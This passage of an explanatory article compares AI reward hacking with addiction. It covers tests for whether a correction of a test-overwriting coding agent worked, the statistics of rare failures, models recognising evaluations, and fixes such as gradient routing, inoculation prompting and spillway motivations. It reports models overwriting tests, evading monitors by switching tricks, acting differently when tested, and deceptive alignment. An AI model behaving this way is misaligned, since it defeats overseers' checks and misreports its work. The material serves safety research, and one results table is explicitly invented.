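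If the correction fails, the developer can go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the agent saved before it began to cheat. This discards anything useful the agent has learned since, and the checkpoint may not be early enough. In *Countdown-Code*, the source of the later cheating was already in the SFT examples, before the models showed any sign of it.

Developers also control everything the agent sees during correction, whereas outpatients still encounter reminders of drinking, such as bars. A model also can't refuse treatment, as patients did in a 1979 study that Conklin and Tiffany describe. O'Brien and colleagues asked people addicted to heroin to inject salt water, or heroin while naltrexone blocked its effect. The patients found this so frustrating that they refused to continue after a few attempts. The date agent can go through thousands of unrewarded overwrites, although GRPO will use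 them to update the model only if other attempts in the same group score better.

Other differences make the engineer's job harder. Once customers can fine-tune the agent, the developer may not know what data they use. Rare cheating also adds up across many users. If the corrected agent cheats on one task in 100,000 and its copies handle ten million tasks a day, they will cheat about 100 times a day, but a test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of catching even one case. Identical copies also share their weaknesses, so a prompt that revives the exploit in one will probably revive it in the rest, whereas patients relapse for different reasons and at different times.

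A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 seemed to in peralice's experiment. Patients can hide their drug use from a doctor too, so contingency management relies on urine samples, which show what a patient took outside the clinic. There is no comparably simple test for what a model would do outside an evaluation.

### When "addiction" is more than a name

The most direct published comparison assumes a much more capable agent than the date agent. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner compare people addicted to drugs with deceptively aligned AI, which behaves well in training to protect a different goal. Mir-Montazeri, who has treated addiction as a doctor on a psychiatric ward, describes learning to judge patients by their actions rather than their words. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner argue that severe addiction leaves a person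 almost single-minded, and that lying follows naturally when getting the drug depends on people who would refuse to help if they knew the truth.

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner then suggest an AI version of each treatment, but their essay doesn't test any of them. The counterpart to medicines that reduce craving is editing whatever inside the model represents reward. The counterpart to methadone, which replaces heroin with a less harmful opioid, is offering the model a less harmful goal. For group therapy, they suggest a set of AI systems that watch one another for signs of misalignment.

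It also describes two ways the comparison fails. People with addictions aren't usually hiding from someone who could rewrite their goals, so their lying doesn't meet the technical definition of deceptive alignment. Long drug use also tends to damage a person's thinking, which limits the harm they can do, and nothing similar limits an AI. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner therefore recommend using the comparison only within limits that other evidence has established.

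Their clinical advice also needs some caution. They call a patient's own motivation absolutely essential, but contingency management changes behaviour with vouchers, and most of the soldiers who used drugs in Vietnam stopped after they left. This evidence only partly conflicts with their claim, since people who enter treatment trials usually have some wish to quit. For an AI agent, the advice applies only if the agent has goals that could favour or resist change, and an agent that overwrites test files out of habit may have no such goals.

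The essay quotes a medical definition of addiction as a relapsing disorder with three features: a compulsion to take the drug, loss of control over how much is taken, and a bad emotional state when the drug is unavailable. Models have no drug receptors or withdrawal, and they don't crave anything when switched off, so evidence about medicines such as methadone doesn't apply to them.

Researchers can compare some of the behaviour with addiction if they measure it. Che and Wu's phrase "reward-channel addiction" is accurate in that a visible payoff controlled what their agents did. But the agents were still doing what training had rewarded. To fully justify the word "addiction", a developer would have to show that an agent keeps using an exploit after it stops earning reward, chooses it over honest work that it can do and that earns more reward, and returns to it after a correction more readily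 than an agent that never used it would take it up.

Çağatan and Zhao's Boat Race models kept stepping back and forth over one arrow when proper laps would have earned more, but they had never completed a lap. Because the behaviour looks compulsive, a developer might call it an addiction and start planning for relapse, when the first thing to try would be showing the model a lap.

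## How can a developer test a correction, and what can be done if it fails?

Suppose a developer has trained the date agent on honest repairs, and it has stopped overwriting its test files. Before releasing the agent, the developer can run five tests, each of which rules out a different way the correction might have failed. The developer also needs a comparison agent that never learned the exploit. To build one, the developer can lock its test files from the start and keep the rest of its training the same, including the correction examples.

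### The tests in order

The table shows invented results for the date agent on the tests. Every row except the last gives the number of jobs, out of 300, in which the agent overwrote its test file.

| Test | Date agent | Comparison agent | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary jobs, before the correction | 291 | 3 | The "habit" is something any agent would do |
| 2a. New jobs of the same kind, after the correction | 0 | 2 | The agent memorised the correction examples |
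| 2b. Java jobs, with the test file in another folder | 24 | 3 | The agent learned only "not here" |
| 3. Jobs where only overwriting can pass | 9 | 7 | The agent behaves only while honest work pays |
| 4. The same jobs, after training on unrelated maths | 15 | 12 | Ordinary training undoes the correction |
| 5. RL that rewards overwriting: steps until half of attempts cheat | 40 | 130 | Something that speeds up relearning has survived |

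The developer should choose the jobs, the detection method and the pass mark before starting the correction, to avoid later picking ones that make the correction look successful. The first test also needs the comparison agent, because a model may already follow misleading cues. In the five-method comparison, GPT-OSS-20B followed most of the misleading cues before anyone had planted the exploit.

The second test should include settings that resemble the original training. Dubiński and colleagues corrected a GPT-4o model with 10,000 harmless chats. When a prompt resembled its earlier code training, the corrected model gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, but that was about ten times as often as with other prompts.

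The date agent fails test 2b, so the developer adds Java jobs to the correction and trains again. Java is now in the training data and can't serve as a new setting, so the developer tests the agent on Rust instead and finds two overwrites in 300 jobs. The remaining rows describe the agent after this second round of training.

In the third test, the developer gives the agent functions with contradictory tests, leaves the test file writable and tells the agent that its score depends on passing, but does no training. The agent cheats on two more jobs in 300 than the comparison agent, a gap that could easily be chance. The fourth test repeats these jobs after further training on maths problems. Cheating rises by about the same amount in both agents, which suggests a general effect of the maths data rather than a relapse. This training shouldn't include honest coding work, because that would act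 as another round of correction.

The last test trains copies of both agents with a reward that favours overwriting. Both learn to cheat, as any capable agent would, but the date agent learns in less than a third of the steps. Something of the old habit has therefore survived, even though the agent passed the earlier tests. Equal speeds would have been encouraging but would not have proved that the habit was erased. PEARL, by He and colleagues, held up well against further bad examples, but nobody has tested it this way on a rewarded exploit.

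Given these results, the developer could reasonably keep the agent on its own servers and repeat the tests after every round of training, but publishing the weights would let a customer bring the exploit back in 40 steps.

An agent that refused every job would pass the second, third and fourth tests. The developer therefore also needs to lock the test file and count honest repairs. If the comparison agent repairs 41% of the functions and the corrected agent repairs 37%, the correction may have reduced the agent's ability. A drop to 10% would suggest that the agent had stopped opening test files.

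### What zero exploits in 300 trials proves

If an agent's true exploit rate is π, the chance of seeing no exploits in n independent trials is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials, the limit is 0.99%, so an agent that cheats on about one job in a hundred could still pass. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derived this limit for small drug trials and warned against concluding that a treatment is harmless just because no patient in a small group had a bad reaction. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit.

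A limit of 1% is not very reassuring for a widely used agent. If customers give the date agent two million jobs a day, it could overwrite 20,000 test files a day despite having passed the 300-trial test. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 trials with no exploits. A 300-trial test would also have a 29% chance of missing the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found at a rate of 0.41%.

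The formula also holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose the developer runs 30 jobs ten times each. If the agent either always or never cheats on a given job, those 300 runs count as only 30 trials, and the limit is 9.5%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give every prompt its own probability pᵢ of producing the bad behaviour. If the model answers each prompt once, the chance of at least one failure is:

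1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A few prompts often account for most of this risk. Suppose one job in 10,000 has an unusual folder layout that leads the date agent to overwrite the tests 90% of the time. A random sample of 300 jobs would have a 97% chance of containing no overwrites, but two million jobs would produce about 180.

Jones and colleagues try to predict such cases from smaller tests. They measure how likely the model is to misbehave on each prompt, even when its actual answer is fine, and take the ten riskiest prompts. Because extreme values often follow a regular pattern, they can extrapolate from these ten to the worst prompt in a larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The method works only if the test prompts come from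 the same mix as real use, and the forecasts can change a lot depending on which prompts are sampled.

### How a clean test can mislead

A test of 300 jobs covers only one set of weights, and training again with a different random seed can produce a model that behaves very differently. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that could give it an unwanted persona, using a method meant to suppress that persona. Under one system prompt, some copies never adopted the persona, while others did in up to 90% of answers. A developer who releases one model must test that model, but to claim that a method works, they must repeat the whole correction and count each run as one trial. If three runs all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 63% by the same formula.

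A detector that misses a random fifth of overwrites only slightly weakens the test, because a clean result on 300 jobs then allows a true rate of up to about 1.2% instead of 1%. But if the detector misses every case of a certain kind, such as hardcoded answers, more trials won't reveal those cases. The developer should read a sample of the answers that the detector passed, as well as the ones it flagged.

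The agent may also recognise that it is in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by the UK AI Security Institute about two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified test situations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who only searched the models' reasoning for mentions of testing would have concluded that Opus 4.6 recognised fewer tests.

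Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether a model's internal activity shows that it has recognised a test when its reasoning doesn't mention it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. The model added the sign on 99.7% of MMLU exam questions and 14.8% of ordinary chats. They tried three families of tools, including ten simple probes, on the activity before the sign, but none reliably predicted the sign. The model seemed to rely on obvious cues, such as the format of exam questions, so subtler recognition may be even harder to detect.

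A developer can partly avoid the problem of models recognising tests by testing on real jobs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next answer. The model judged these to be tests about as rarely as it did conversations in real use. The forecasts of how often it would misbehave were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

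The largest forecasting error was for a form of reward hacking called calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. For the date agent, a replay would have to reproduce the customer's files and permissions, because an agent can't overwrite a test file that is missing from the replay.

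### If the correction fails

The most thorough response is to return to an earlier checkpoint and give up whatever the agent has learned since. A checkpoint from the start of RL may not be early enough. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Qwen3-8B cheated on 4.7% of problems before RL began, after being trained on the contaminated examples from *Countdown-Code*. The developer must also change something before retraining, or the agent will probably find the exploit again.

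One option is to retrain on cleaned data, which requires finding the bad examples and running training again. The risk is that the filter misses some of them. The gradient-routing researchers tested this on Qwen3-32B, using records of AI agents doing coding tasks, half of which contained cheating. They had labelled a fifth of the cheating records, and removing only those left one of the highest cheating rates of any method they tried. Removing all the cheating records brought the rate below about 5% on 99 new tasks. But when a prompt told that model to cheat, it did so on about 30% of tasks, the same as before training, so the clean data had not reduced the original model's tendency to cheat on request.

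The developer could instead repair the environment by locking the test file and closing any other holes. This takes engineering time, but every later model benefits. Even a partial repair can help. When the gradient-routing researchers blocked cheating on half of their arithmetic problems and told the model which ones, every method they tested performed about equally well on the real task. The habit may still remain in the agent's current weights, however, and the agent may find a hole the developer has missed.

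The easiest option is to tell the agent not to cheat, as OpenAI told its coding agent to avoid mentioning goblins. This needs no training and takes effect immediately. However, the agent may ignore the instruction on hard jobs, and a customer who controls the prompt can delete it. Read-only test files are safer where the job allows them, because they don't depend on the agent obeying. An instruction is a reasonable stopgap until the developer has a better fix, but it is less suitable for a model whose weights anyone can download.

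### Steering an exploit into removable parts

Gradient routing prepares for removal before the agent learns to cheat. In training, a gradient says how to change each weight, and routing controls which weights a given example is allowed to change. The October 2026 study calls its version GRAFT. It freezes the original model and adds two small sets of new neurons to every layer, a "retain" set for wanted behaviour and a "forget" set for the exploit. Training then goes as follows:

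1. The model attempts a task with both sets switched on and receives its normal reward, even if it cheats.
2. A monitor flags the cheating it can detect.
3. An unflagged attempt updates both sets. A flagged attempt updates only the forget set, at double strength, so that cheating is reinforced as much overall as it would be without routing.
4. In between, the model practises tasks that offer no chance to cheat, with only the retain set switched on and learning.
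5. After training, the developer deletes the forget set.

GRAFT also changes how GRPO compares answers. Suppose the date agent makes eight attempts. Six flagged overwrites and one honest success each earn 1, and one honest failure earns 0. Ordinary GRPO gives the honest success an advantage of about +0.4 and the honest failure about −2.6, so training would mostly teach the retain set to avoid what the agent did honestly. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average, which changes the two advantages to +1.5 and −1.5.

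The monitor never affects the reward, so the agent gains nothing by hiding its cheating. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B played the Countdown number game, in which it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number is used exactly once, or swapping in an easier problem. The monitor detected every case of the first method and none of the other two.

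Without any intervention, the model used the first trick on most problems. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, that trick disappeared, but the model learned to remove the rule about numbers, and did so on about 26% of problems. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who could see only the training score and the monitor's flags would have picked a penalised model as the best one produced by the ordinary methods, although it cheated on 28% of problems.

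Under GRAFT, the model cheated on up to 38% of problems while both sets were switched on. After the researchers deleted the forget set, it cheated on an average of 1.6% across eight training runs, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. It also solved about 16 percentage points more problems honestly than the starting model. The model never came to rely on the undetectable tricks, probably because the detectable one already earned full reward, leaving little reason to look for others. When the researchers used the same two sets without routing, the model still cheated on about 22% of problems after one set was deleted.

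The researchers saw a similar pattern in six toy tasks with a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, using three runs per method. In one task, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned a small bonus each time it used "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor missed "indeed". The penalised model said "indeed" all the time, while GRAFT suppressed all four words. The GRAFT model also cheated less than the penalised model when the monitor caught only a tenth of the detectable cases, though it often did worse at the real task.

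GRAFT can fail badly when the detected cheating in the forget set is too little like the cheating the monitor misses. In a toy task about addition, the researchers swapped which words the monitor could see, and the cleaned model then cheated about 60% of the time. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model cheated on everything, so the retain set contained no honest answers for it to learn from. Penalties worked slightly better there because they pushed the model to try something else.

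In the experiment on coding records, GRAFT used only the labelled fifth of the cheating as its flagged data. When prompted to cheat, the cleaned model didn't cheat on any of the 99 tasks, and it solved about as many honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data. But the researchers ran each method only once, and most methods gave similar results without the prompt to cheat. They also note that a model that won't cheat when told to may simply be failing to follow instructions, which isn't always desirable.

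GRAFT has to be in place before the agent learns the exploit, because deleting the forget set removes only what that set has learned. In tests on other coding problems, a group from LeetCode, the trained model cheated on 39.6% with both sets switched on and 9.9% after the forget set was deleted. The starting model had cheated on 11.5%, so most of the cheating that was there before GRAFT remained. The date agent's exploit is in its ordinary weights, and adding a forget set now would not move it. The developer would have to return to an earlier checkpoint, add the two sets and repeat the training. None of these experiments measured how quickly a cleaned model relearns its exploit, which is the last test in the sequence.

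### Preparing a model before it cheats

Inoculation prompting also has to start before or during the training that rewards the exploit. The developer adds a line to the training prompts saying that cheating is acceptable there, and removes it before release. The model can then associate cheating with that line, instead of becoming more likely to cheat or misbehave in general.

Inoculation can work well against wider misconduct, but the inoculation line may become a trigger. Without inoculation, the GPT-4.1 models with the unwanted Adolf Hitler persona gave his name in 31% of answers to a trigger prompt. With inoculation, seven of the ten copies did so in at most 1% of answers. Restoring the line brought the rate close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back at substantial rates. A developer who tells an inoculated date agent not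 to cheat should therefore check that the instruction doesn't cause it to cheat.

Dubiński and colleagues found less of this when GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, as models do in RL. In a different experiment, after the model trained on its own answers, the original line produced misaligned answers about 12% of the time, and similar or opposite lines produced none. After training on another model's answers, the rate with the original line was 22%.

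Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving the model a harmless motive for cheating, named after the channel that safely releases a dam's excess water. Before RL, the model would learn to want a high score on its current task and nothing beyond that. If RL then rewards cheating, it should strengthen this motive rather than a more dangerous one, such as a desire for power. In deployment, the developer tells the model that it will receive the maximum score whatever it does, which should leave it no reason to cheat. This wouldn't stop an agent that overwrites test files out of habit, and the motive might crowd out the better motives that are supposed to take over.

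In the first experiment, *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems that no honest solution could pass. Before RL, the model was trained on invented documents about an AI with a spillway motive, then on 200 examples of reasoning like that AI's. After RL, it cheated about 10% of the time when the prompt promised full marks. Without the 200 examples, it cheated about 100% of the time. Models that had only a general inoculation prompt cheated about 50% of the time. Those whose prompt described the exact trick cheated about 0% of the time, but a developer who knows the trick could usually penalise or filter it.

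The examples used the same trick that RL later rewarded, so the result may be weaker in practice. Commenters on *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* also pointed out that the model may have learned to cheat only under the training prompt, so any different prompt might have reduced the cheating. A developer could help test this by changing a few words of the training prompt without promising full marks.

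The spillway proposal relies partly on documents that change how a model thinks about cheating, but a separate experiment showed that such documents can backfire. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way for developers to find flaws. They then used RL to teach it to cheat on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. To measure its wider misconduct, they averaged ten scores for behaviour such as deceiving users, blackmail and framing a colleague.

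The documents led the model to describe reward hacking more favourably, keep to that view when challenged and approve more of its own cheating. But after RL it was more misaligned than models that had not been given the documents. Its four runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55, while the five runs without documents scored from 0.25 to 0.36. Chance alone would put all four scores above the other five less than 1% of the time, since that is only one of 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five. In the same training, inoculation prompts kept misconduct close to the level of models trained on repaired problems that made cheating impossible.

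Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. Models probably learn in pretraining that cheating goes with other bad behaviour, and the documents may have strengthened that link by discussing cheating so much. In a further experiment, about 19,000 documents linked reward hacking to a style of ethical reasoning, and the model adopted that style after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny tested only one model and one set of problems, and a larger or more specific set of documents might work better. But a developer who asked the model from the earlier experiment for its views on cheating would have thought it was ready for RL.
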